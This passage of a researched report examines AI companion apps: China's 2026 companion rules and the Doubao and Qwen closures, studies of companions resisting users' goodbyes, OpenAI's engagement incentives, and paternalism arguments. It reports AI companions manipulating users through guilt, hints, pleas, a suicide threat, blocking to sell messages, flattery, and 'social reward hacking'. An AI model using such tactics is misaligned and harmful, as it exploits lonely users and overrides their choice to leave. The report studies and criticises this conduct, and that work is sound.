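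None of these provisions required companies to take companions away from adults, and Article 6 encourages companies to expand into companionship for elderly people. The closures were the companies' own response to the rules, or at least to the uncertainty around them.

The companions were "agents", characters that users built by choosing a background, a personality and a voice. Tencent removed the feature from Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance told Doubao's users on 3 July that their agents would go offline on 15 July, and Alibaba announced on 4 July that Qwen's humanlike and user-created agents would stop on 10 July. These dates come from Stanciuc (2026), *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*.

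The two services differed more in what users could do after the agents stopped. For three months, until 15 October, Doubao's users could still see their data and move their characters to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app. Qwen's users lost access to their agents' settings and earlier conversations, with no comparable transfer period. Qwen's closure was "immediate" in this sense, although users had warning.

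Both companies suggested that users save important conversations through screenshots, exports or other means (Lv, 2026, *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*). A warning can make the loss easier, but six days is little time to copy two years of daily conversation, especially for someone who doesn't open the app until the weekend.

The companies' reasons are not entirely clear. Doubao's notice mentioned adjustments to the product's functions. Lv reports that both companies cited uncertainty about the rules, for which regulators had not yet published detailed standards. Analysts quoted by Lv expect other companies to move risky companion features from their main apps into separate ones.

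That would make commercial sense. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen about 166 million, so either company could lose far more if regulators suspended its main app than if it dropped one feature. Sexual content may also have played a part. Chinese companies had already tightened their controls, mainly because of suggestive chats, and in June 2025 regulators in Shanghai had summoned the operator of the companion app Zhumengdao over content that harmed minors.

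ByteDance's transfer offer directed people who had lost a companion to Maoxiang, an app devoted to AI characters, which suggests that reducing attachment was not its main aim. Maoxiang's safeguards were also weaker than the rules for minors might suggest. Just Security found that the app's privacy policy, updated the day the rules took effect, said only that the app "may" verify a user's age. Minor mode could start when users identified themselves as underage. Otherwise, a user or guardian had to turn it on.

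In that mode, only four characters remained: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a tutor in classical Chinese. These characters are unlikely to act as romantic partners, so a 13-year-old who wants an AI boyfriend has an obvious reason not to mention her age.

### Grief, complaints and attempts to rebuild

Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years, cried for days after losing him. She compared the closure to parents forcing a couple apart. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes other users complaining on social media, deleting the apps in protest or urging people to call the companies and the authorities. Some parents who had worried about their young children using AI companions were relieved.

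A user surnamed Chen was harmed by her AI companion but still wanted it back. In November 2025 she created a Doubao agent modeled on her former boyfriend, using recordings of his voice. By the time of the closure they had exchanged more than 35,000 messages, or roughly 150 a day. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes her chatting as an addiction, but does not quote her saying so. The chatting made her cling to the past, and she came to value the agent, which was more attentive than her former boyfriend, above her memories of him.

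When Doubao closed the feature, Chen was overcome with grief. She joined a group defending users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a new version of her former boyfriend on another platform, but none of it felt the same. She said she would "be very willing to pay" if Doubao brought the feature back.

Chen still wanted her companion after the closure removed it, at least in the first weeks. A longer separation might still help her, and many users may have moved on without speaking to a journalist.

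Her efforts were typical of those described in *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the first study of users' reactions to the Chinese closures. The researchers analyzed 89 posts on the social platform RedNote, with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, and paraphrased what people wrote to protect their privacy.

Some users kept the original agent and waited for it to come back while trying out a replacement. Others moved character descriptions, chat histories, pictures and voice recordings to a new app. They rewrote their instructions, asked the companion to summarize its own personality and memories, and tested whether the new version could recall them. One user found that the companion seemed like somebody else after the move. Another, who had spent nearly three years with a companion, doubted that a copy of its memories and character would be the same individual.

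Users who moved to a new app also depended on that company's decisions. A few people tried to avoid this by running a model on their own equipment or connecting to one directly, which takes money or technical skill. People who can do neither have to trust that the new app won't close too.

Users disagreed about whom to blame. Some thought Doubao and Qwen could have kept their companions, since other apps had kept theirs. Others said those apps might have different functions or better safeguards. Users also disagreed about tactics, because some protests could endanger companions that other people still had.

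Like the earlier studies of forum posts, this one can't show how common any reaction was. Also, 31 of the 120 posts the researchers had chosen were gone by the time they collected the discussions. Posts written after the closures had the highest share missing, at 14 of 34. If people deleted posts because they felt better, or because they no longer wanted to be associated with the protest, the remaining posts would give a distorted picture of how users were coping.

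### The official case

The state news agency's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (Xinhua, 2026) presents the rules as a response to emotional dependence and withdrawal from other people. In the article, Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, argues that children and older adults are especially likely to become attached to AI. Experts also warn that people who get used to conversations without conflict may become worse at handling real relationships. Stopping companies from pursuing dependence would address that danger before anyone had to prove in court that they were harmed.

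The main figures come from a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center. Over 60% had used AI, and more than 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and did not want to talk to real people. The second figure is worrying, but it doesn't measure dependence, because a teenager might give that answer after a bad week at school and still see friends.

Xinhua also doesn't make clear whether the 20% refers to all the minors surveyed or only to those who had used AI. If it refers only to those who had used AI, the share of all those surveyed could be as low as about 12%. The questions were about AI in general, so they don't show how many of these children used an AI companion. The survey also can't establish whether AI made them avoid people or whether they turned to AI because people had treated them badly.

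Even if a fifth of Chinese minors preferred AI to people, this would support special protection for minors, not taking away an adult's AI companion. The rules on adults need other evidence to support them, such as the experiments and user accounts from other countries. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California quoted by ABC News, thinks the psychological risks seen in the United States gave the Chinese government a strong incentive to act.

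### Objections to the closures

One objection is that showing pop-ups or closing an app doesn't remove the loneliness that made someone want a companion. Zhang (2026), in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should look for ways to support people who seek comfort from AI. She mentions a woman who said that other people called her melodramatic when she complained about her misfortunes and that only AI listened.

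Adults also lost support that they had chosen and that some believed was helping them. A postgraduate in Kunming told Sixth Tone that her agent, based on a video game character, had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. She had at times chatted with it for more than five hours a day, which might reasonably worry an outsider. But the closure applied to her without anyone assessing whether she was dependent.

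Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, was not especially attached to AI but had relied on it when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. A companion may be useful to someone in her position for a few months and then matter less as she makes friends. If the service closed during those months, she would lose it when she needed it most.

Lv reports that some users thought the companies could have taken less drastic measures, such as requiring identity checks or charging for access, if the main concern was children. Identity checks would have let adults keep their companions, but with less privacy. Charging would have done little for dependent adults, since a user like Chen would have paid.

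Some people also suspect the government's motives. China's population is shrinking, and the government encourages people to have more children. Song told ABC News that any app gets banned for "getting women too engaged to give birth in real life", and ABC News reported that many other Chinese people share this view.

This remains a suspicion. The rules mention neither births nor marriage, and no reported document or official statement connects them with the birth rate. The rules also still allow adults to have virtual partners, which would be odd if the aim were to push women toward marriage. But governments don't always state their motives, and people who already distrust official advice about having children may find the explanation plausible.

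### What happened when China limited gaming

China has restricted young people's video gaming since the 2000s. Rules from 2019 allowed minors 90 minutes of online play on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays. In 2021 the government cut this to one hour in the evening, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. These hard limits are much stricter than a reminder after two hours.

In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023), Zendle, Flick and colleagues tested whether the 2019 limits had reduced heavy play. They used records of more than 7 billion hours of play, sampled from some 2.4 billion player profiles. Heavy play did not fall. Accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the limits as before, an increase the researchers considered too small to be meaningful. A further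 analysis of the 2021 rules gave similar results.

The study's main weakness is that the records did not identify players' ages. If minors had made up a tenth of heavy players and half of them had stopped, the number of heavy players would have fallen by only 5%, and a small rise among adults could have hidden that drop. The data also came from only part of the industry. The result therefore doesn't prove that the limits failed with children, but it also provides no evidence that they worked.

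Companies in China identify minors through phone numbers and national identity numbers, but Just Security notes that a minor can register with an adult's. A child who uses a grandparent's number to play games at midnight could likely use it to access a virtual partner too.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. The gaming limits restricted how long minors could play, whereas the companion rules ban certain relationships for minors and leave time limits optional. The closures of July 2026 went further than either by removing the agents for users of every age. Users couldn't get around the closures by lying about their age, though they could still switch to another app.

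### What is known about the effect on dependence

No published study appears to have measured whether the companion rules reduced emotional dependence. The reports and research available by September 2026 cover how users felt and what they did in the first weeks. Some users moved to other services. According to Sixth Tone, several chatbot services reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began to require identity checks. Smaller apps had kept running. The reports do not include how many users moved, how many stopped altogether or whether those who moved chatted less than before.

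The companies have some of the missing information. They must give regulators safety assessments that include the number of users, their ages and the time they spend, but the rules don't require the companies to publish them.

Researchers could follow and compare people who were equally attached to agents on Doubao and Qwen before the closures, since one app gave users three months to transfer a companion and the other gave them no transfer period. As with Character.AI's ban, they would need to count use of every chatbot. The result would still be uncertain because the two apps attracted different users, but it could show whether an easy transfer mainly spares people grief or also prolongs their dependence.

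## Companions that resist goodbyes, and the commercial incentive

China's rules forbid companies from designing companions with the goal of making users dependent. But a company may earn more from people who find it hard to leave, and many companion apps try to keep the conversation going when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how often apps do this and how people react.

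### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The researchers held 200 short conversations on each of the six most-downloaded companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a prewritten goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read every reply and labeled it emotionally manipulative if it used an emotional appeal to override the user's decision to leave.

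Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) were manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness companion from a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit. None of its 200 replies were manipulative, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

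| Tactic | Example | Share of the manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Claiming to suffer if the user leaves | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Hinting that the user will miss something | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 16% |
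| Pretending to hold the user back | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion simply carries on talking | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. All the replies came after only four exchanges in a new conversation, so the apps don't use these tactics only on long-standing users. Desmond's companion might respond differently after years of evening talks, but the study can't show how. On apps with many characters, the researchers chose popular ones, and less popular characters might resist goodbyes more or less often.

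Most conversations don't include a goodbye. In three collections of real conversations, users said goodbye in 11.5% of those on Flourish, 11.8% of those in an earlier week-long experiment and 23.2% of those on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share was much higher in long conversations. If 12% of conversations include a goodbye and 37% of the replies to those goodbyes are manipulative, a user would meet one of these tactics in about 4% of conversations, or about once a day for Leila, who talks to her companion 25 times a day.

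The researchers don't know whether companies ask for these replies. A model that has learned from romantic fiction, in which lovers often protest at parting, might produce them without anyone intending it. Training a model to prolong conversations could have the same result. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot, explicitly optimized it for engagement. Whatever the cause, Flourish's result suggests that companies can avoid the problem. A report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, argues that the risks of chatbots depend heavily on design choices as well as the underlying models (CDT, 2026).

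Replika responded to the study by saying that its companion lets users log off easily and even encourages them to take breaks.

### Whether the tactics keep people talking

In an experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. The researchers then had them send a goodbye, and Jessie responded either neutrally or with one of five tactics from the apps. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

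In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges on an invented app and rated how much it would make them want to stop using the app. The table combines both sets of results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hinting that the user will miss something | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
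| Pretending to hold the user back | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claiming to suffer if the user leaves | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The "up to 14×" increase in engagement reported in the paper's summary refers to the rise from 0.23 messages to 3.60. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added about three messages and 82 seconds. That is little for one conversation, but if it happened to Leila every day with the same effect, it would take up about eight hours a year.

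People who really want to leave might be harder to keep in a conversation. The participants said goodbye because the study told them to, so few had a pressing reason to go. Even so, when the researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, they found that participants said again that they were leaving in about three-quarters of them. In 43%, participants responded politely.

When the companion, Jessie, hinted at something more to say, participants stayed mainly out of curiosity. The pushier replies made some people angry, and they sent a few sharp messages, but their anger didn't make them stay longer. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed, and guilt made no detectable difference. The finding about guilt may not apply to long relationships, because participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes.

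Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked equally well after five-minute and fifteen-minute conversations. Among people who had talked for fifteen minutes, curiosity averaged 68 out of 100 after the hint and 52 after a neutral goodbye. Enjoyment averaged 57 after the hint and 58 after the neutral goodbye.

The tactics can also drive users away. Claiming to suffer and pretending to hold the user back greatly increased people's wish to stop using the app. The hint did not, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. De Freitas (2026), in a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, added that people who notice manipulative intent are less likely to stay out of curiosity. A company that wanted more use with little harm to its reputation would therefore choose the hint over the other two tactics.

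### Young adults who dated a companion

Accounts of longer relationships include harsher behavior. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romance with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Most participants used companion apps, but some had relationships with general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

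When one woman tried to break up with her companion on Character.AI, it wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." Another user had based the companion on a mentally ill character from a book the woman hadn't read. She knew the companion wasn't a real person, but the threat scared her so much that she is afraid to try another AI relationship.

Most of the other attempts to hold on to users were less dramatic. Companions kept asking questions, even when a conversation had reached a natural end. When a student told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying and asked how it was doing, it replied that his remark had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it when his life got better. A woman who used Maoxiang, the ByteDance app that later took in Doubao's companions, told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it.

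In one account, a woman's companion on the app BIMOBIMO would angrily block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. This used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more. She could not know whether the company had planned this, but a company that sells messages makes money from these arguments whether or not it planned them.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users. Their evidence shows what some companions did, but not why. The 16 volunteers chose which chats to share, and a few had already posted publicly about their experiences. Users also write many of the characters, and some want jealousy and drama in a story. Not every companion discouraged other relationships. One woman's Replika told her it might be good to go out and talk to people, although it added that she would always have it. A company can still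 stop its app from threatening suicide, no matter who wrote the character.

### What an extra hour of use is worth

More use doesn't always mean more profit, because the company pays for the computing power behind every reply. If a company paid 0.4 cents per reply and a user got 30 replies an hour, an extra hour would cost the company 12 cents. How that affects profit depends on how the company charges users.

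| How the company charges | Extra revenue | Extra cost | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising: ten ads at 2 cents each | 20 cents | 12 cents | +8 cents |
| Flat subscription: $10 a month | None | 12 cents | −12 cents |
| Payment per message: 2 cents each | 60 cents | 12 cents | +48 cents |

If a break prompt persuades the user to skip that hour, the company loses 8 cents if it relies on advertising and 48 cents if it charges per message. With a flat subscription it saves 12 cents, which is why some Claude subscribers suspected that Claude's advice to go to bed was meant to save computing power. Charging for features, such as pictures of the companion, resembles charging per message if people buy more of them the longer they chat.

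The results depend on the prices. If each ad brought in less than 1.2 cents, the extra hour would lose money under advertising too.

Over several months, however, attachment can also be profitable under a flat subscription. A subscriber who chats for 20 hours a month costs the company $2.40 a month and leaves it $7.60 in profit. If she cancels after four months, it has made $30.40. If she instead becomes attached, doubles her use and stays for a year, the monthly profit falls to $5.20 but the total rises to $62.40. Under advertising, the same change would raise the total from $6.40 to $38.40, because she would see more ads each month and stay longer.

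The most profitable subscriber would be attached but chat very little. Ruth, who chats for 15 minutes three or four nights a week, would cost this company about 50 cents a month, and she has twice tried to stop and failed. The company could willingly show break prompts to heavy users and still have no financial reason to help her quit.

Companies often combine these models. When De Freitas and colleagues ran their tests, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried ads, and every app except Flourish sold paid extras. Of the five apps that sold extras, PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulative goodbyes and Chai had the lowest, so advertising alone doesn't explain the difference. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that long conversations don't guarantee a profit.

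### How OpenAI weighed return rates against safety

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI gave considerable weight to how often people came back to ChatGPT. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some anonymously.

By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. In tests before release, users were more likely to return daily to that month's flattering GPT-4o update, which employees called HH, than to the other candidate versions. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it anyway.

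The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI did not always put engagement first, since GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and outside experts considered it safer. But OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, and in October Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year.

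OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the reporters that OpenAI builds ChatGPT to help users thrive, and she defended tracking return visits with the same reason the company gave in its August post. OpenAI could meet the 5% goal by attracting new users, without making anyone dependent. But in April the return rate was higher for the version that OpenAI soon had to withdraw.

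Some OpenAI employees had raised the risk around 2020, when staff argued over whether Replika should be using the company's technology. They worried about emotional manipulation, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

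### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT carried no ads during these events. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test of ads for American adults on the free version or the cheapest subscription ($8 a month). The ads started in February. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the ad service now has more than 100,000 advertisers and covers 83 countries.

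In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualized advertising revenue at $1 billion. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. The $3 billion rate may overstate a full year's advertising revenue because it includes a shopping peak.

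The money per person is still small. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), so $3 billion would come to $2.50 a year per user. The figure would be higher if it counted only users who see ads, since many subscribers don't.

In its January announcement, OpenAI promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." A column published by Advisor Perspectives (2026) that month predicted that OpenAI would find this harder to keep than its other promises about advertising. Outsiders can't check what OpenAI optimizes for. The promise is also narrow, because OpenAI charges advertisers for views or clicks, among other options, and more frequent visits can produce more of both even if nobody at the company tries to make the visits longer.

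OpenAI also promised that ads would not appear near sensitive topics such as mental health, which may matter more to people who use ChatGPT for comfort. Its placement checks are meant to keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations, and its ad policies name grief, loneliness and relationship distress as examples of personal vulnerability. If the checks work, an hour in which ChatGPT consoles a user after a quarrel uses computing power but earns OpenAI no ad revenue, so the company would have no direct advertising reason to prolong that conversation. But OpenAI could still earn ad revenue from the habit if the user stayed to plan a holiday or came back the next day for a recipe, because ads could appear then.

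OpenAI says ads help cover the cost of the free version. Free users can opt out of ads by accepting a smaller daily usage allowance, which applies whether or not limiting their use helps them.

### Inquiries and complaints

In January 2025, three American advocacy groups filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, accusing Replika's owner of deceptive marketing and of encouraging emotional dependence. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm, particularly to children. Such orders gather information and don't accuse a company of breaking the law.

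The FTC has acted against a similar tactic. Chen and Hiniker describe its case against Match Group, a dating company that, to sell subscriptions, told people someone was interested in them. A permanent order now restricts the company's deceptive advertising and requires it to make cancelling easier. However, Match Group's messages misled people into paying, while a companion that says "one more thing" may take only a minute of the user's time. The precedent would be easier to apply to an app whose hint led to a picture the user had to pay for.

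De Freitas and colleagues think that manipulative goodbyes fit the FTC's description of dark patterns, designs that undermine a user's ability to choose freely. The eight states suing OpenAI claim more broadly that the company worked to build dependency. OpenAI gave its reply about healthy engagement before those suits, so it does not answer them.

Lawmakers have mostly focused on disclosure. But few users need to be told that a chatbot is software, Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas (2026) in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*. A notice that Jessie is software also wouldn't satisfy a user's curiosity about what Jessie was going to say.

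### What could change the incentive

A ban on manipulative goodbyes would be easier to enforce than a ban on encouraging dependence, because regulators can test how an app replies when a user says goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues needed only a script and 200 conversations per app. A test of that size would easily distinguish PolyBuzz from Flourish, but it could not reliably distinguish an app that gives manipulative replies 13% of the time from one that does so 10% of the time.

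The rule could require an app to accept a goodbye without claiming to be hurt, hinting at a secret or asking another question. It would need an exception for users who may be suicidal. If "goodbye" might mean that a user intends to die, the companion should not simply let the conversation end.

Such a ban would not affect the many conversations that end without a goodbye, and companies could bring people back in other ways. When one woman in Chen and Hiniker's study visited her boyfriend's city, her companion sent phone notifications asking why she was with someone else. Chen and Hiniker therefore recommend that companions accept a breakup gracefully, match the user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it, and stop ending every message with a question.

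Companies could also publish data on use and well-being, but the data would be useful only if it showed both together. If OpenAI had been required to report how often people returned to each version it tested in April 2025, and whether they felt lonelier or had tried to cut down, HH's higher return rate might have looked less like a success. Regulators would have to set common definitions so that companies couldn't choose the ones that made them look best. The data would also have to cover people who stopped using the product, since they might include those it harmed most.

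An outside auditor could check details that a public report would leave out, such as whether a company rewards its model for longer conversations during training. This would help settle whether manipulative goodbyes are deliberate. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests regular independent audits of AI advertising systems and a strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and those that align the model. The separation would not have prevented the release of HH, because ChatGPT had no ads then and the pressure came from return rates. Audits should therefore cover every measure of engagement that influences a company's decisions. A regulator should choose the auditor, because a firm that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

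A company acting alone may fear losing users to a rival, as Turley's message suggests. If ChatGPT encouraged Ruth to call a friend and another chatbot always took her side, she might switch. A rule that applied to all competitors would reduce that risk, but it would need to cover general chatbots as well as companion apps. Small foreign apps could still ignore it, and the most attached users might be the most willing to look for them.

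Companies have some reason to drop the crudest tactics, because people who read a companion's pleas or threats said they would want to leave the app. They have much less reason to stop hinting at one more thing, which kept people longest and did not make them want to leave more. De Freitas told Karpas that if the incentive is there, the app will decide, unless people become aware of what it is doing. A binding rule would therefore make the most difference for tactics that users barely notice.

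## Whether a chatbot may limit an adult's use for the adult's own good

A daily cap restricts users themselves, unlike a rule that bars companies from having their chatbots manipulate users who try to say goodbye. An adult can reasonably ask why OpenAI or a government should decide how long she can talk to a chatbot.

In August 2025, after users protested against the first removal of GPT-4o, Sam Altman called user freedom a core principle in a post reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025). He wrote that OpenAI generally planned to "treat adult users like adults", which in some cases would include "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want". He worried about people who feel better after each chat while drifting away from their long-term well-being, "however they define it", and about people who want to use ChatGPT less but feel they cannot, but not about people who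 rely on it a great deal and are getting closer to their own goals. He described these views as personal and not yet OpenAI's official position.

Two months later, Altman used the same principle to justify letting verified adults generate erotica (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). Treating people like adults can therefore mean either pushing back or not interfering, depending on how a company finds out what someone "really" wants.

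### Which interventions are paternalistic

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will benefit them.

Several of the measures companies have taken fail one of these conditions. OpenAI did not give users' own good as its reason for retiring GPT-4o, and Claude's advice to go to bed was apparently an accident. A break prompt that a user can close with a click barely interferes with their use of the chatbot. Dworkin thinks that even a warning on a cigarette packet does not interfere with a smoker's liberty or autonomy.

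It is harder to say whether withdrawing a companion interferes with a user's liberty. Dworkin imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to another child to manage. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is doubtful that the father interfered with anyone's liberty. A company could say that it never owed anyone a companion. This defense is weaker if the company encouraged people to rely on the companion for years, and a government that bans all companies from offering one cannot use it.

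Milder measures are often called nudges. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a way of presenting choices that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. ChatGPT's pop-up and Claude's dashboard both fit this definition. Thaler and Sunstein call their approach "libertarian paternalism", but Dworkin argues that "benevolence" would describe it just as well, because nudging as they define it need not interfere with anyone's liberty.

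Some nudges are still objectionable because people don't know about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one plausible view is that a nudge limits someone's autonomy if it would stop working once she knew about it and rejected it. Redirection could fail this test when a user thinks the suggestion to call a friend is her companion's own opinion. A company could label such replies, perhaps without making them less effective. In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, a default option worked equally well when researchers explained why they had chosen it.

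### The argument for intervening

A cap or ban that an adult does not want needs a stronger defense than a nudge. The argument for one has five premises:

1. Emotional dependence on a chatbot harms some users.
2. Their wish to continue is not fully voluntary, or it conflicts with what they want on reflection.
3. The intervention reduces the harm.
4. No milder measure would do.
5. Whoever intervenes can be trusted to judge all this.

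The premises of an argument for limiting an adult's use for their own good have to be true of that person and of the particular limit. Evidence that dependence harms one user is not enough to justify capping another user's time for that reason.

### Whether the chatbot causes the harm

Emotional dependence by definition includes damage to the rest of a person's life, so the dispute is about whether the chatbot causes that damage. Nguyen and colleagues found emotional dependence together with harm to the user 25 times in the transcripts they studied. One participant was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". But a person with no one else to talk to might be just as sad without the AI.

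Research does not settle whether limiting an adult's chatbot use would be for their own good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes some studies that link heavy companion use to loneliness and dependence, others in which chatbots reduced loneliness, and one that found no measurable effect. It also reports that people's existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use.

Defenders of intervention can reply that their argument requires only that some users are harmed. A chatbot can make a lonely person's situation worse even if it did not cause her loneliness, and participants in the Stanford experiment were slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI. This is enough to accept that some users are harmed, but not to identify them. Limiting every adult's use would require much better evidence than limiting the use of someone whose life is visibly getting worse.

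### Whether the wish to continue is the user's own

In a classic example from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill argues that an official may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the official should just warn him, since no one else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes an exception for children, people who are delirious, and people in a "state of excitement or absorption" that keeps them from thinking clearly.

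A user in an intense conversation at two in the morning may well be absorbed in this sense. But absorption passes, so it justifies interrupting the user, not banning them for a month.

Philosophers call a view like Mill's soft paternalism, but they define it differently. Dworkin's soft paternalist may stop someone only to find out whether he is acting voluntarily and knows the facts. If the man knows the bridge is unsafe and still wants to cross, the official must let him go. The philosopher Joel Feinberg similarly thought it permissible to inform people who are not acting fully voluntarily and to point out flaws in their reasoning, provided that others then respect a voluntary choice. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) defines soft paternalism more broadly, as the view that paternalism is justified only when the person's choice of the restricted action was not substantially voluntary. Dworkin's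 definition would let a chatbot stop Ruth for long enough to ask whether she really wants to continue, while Arneson's might let it keep her out every evening she is acting compulsively. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop even a user who had chosen freely and knew the risks.

Asking what Ruth thinks of her own urge helps to decide whether her choice is voluntary. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that a person, in his sense, is someone who cares about which of her desires move her to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. When he takes the drug, a force that he does not accept as his own moves him to do it. Ruth, who has twice tried to stop, is in a similar position, and so is Altman's user who wants to use ChatGPT less but feels unable to.

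Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who has the same craving and is glad to have it. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, the willing addict acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug but lacks free will, because the craving would make him take it whether or not he approved. A contented chatbot user may therefore be less free than she feels, and she might find out only if she tried to stop.

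But what people want on reflection is not always more truly their own than what they want in the moment. Desmond might wish he were less fond of his companion only because he thinks his card partners would laugh at him. If the company acted on that wish, it would be giving his embarrassment more weight than his affection.

The chatbot may also have shaped what the user wants. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually treat a person's goals as fixed and try to make an AI serve them. But a long relationship with a chatbot changes those goals. An AI can then meet its own measure of success by changing the user instead of serving her, for example by flattering her until she wants longer conversations. Kirk and colleagues call this "social reward hacking" and think it may be most worrying when nobody intends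 it.

An adult's choice to use a companion may be a weaker defense of it than it seems, because such choices shift easily. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute chat. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for the next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Some people who had first asked for a human also chose an AI after chatting with one.

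This is not necessarily manipulation. Participants came away thinking that AI gave better emotional support than they had expected, so some may have learned something. Talking to a human also changed preferences. Among people who had first chosen AI, those assigned a human were more likely to want a human next time. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate changes in preferences are hard to distinguish from undue influence.

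The experiments also weaken a common defense of paternalism, that people will be grateful later. A user whom a company forces off a companion may come to prefer being with people and thank the company. If the company had left her alone, she might have come to prefer the companion and been glad that nobody interfered. If people tend to prefer whatever they have just experienced, their later approval doesn't show which outcome was better for them.

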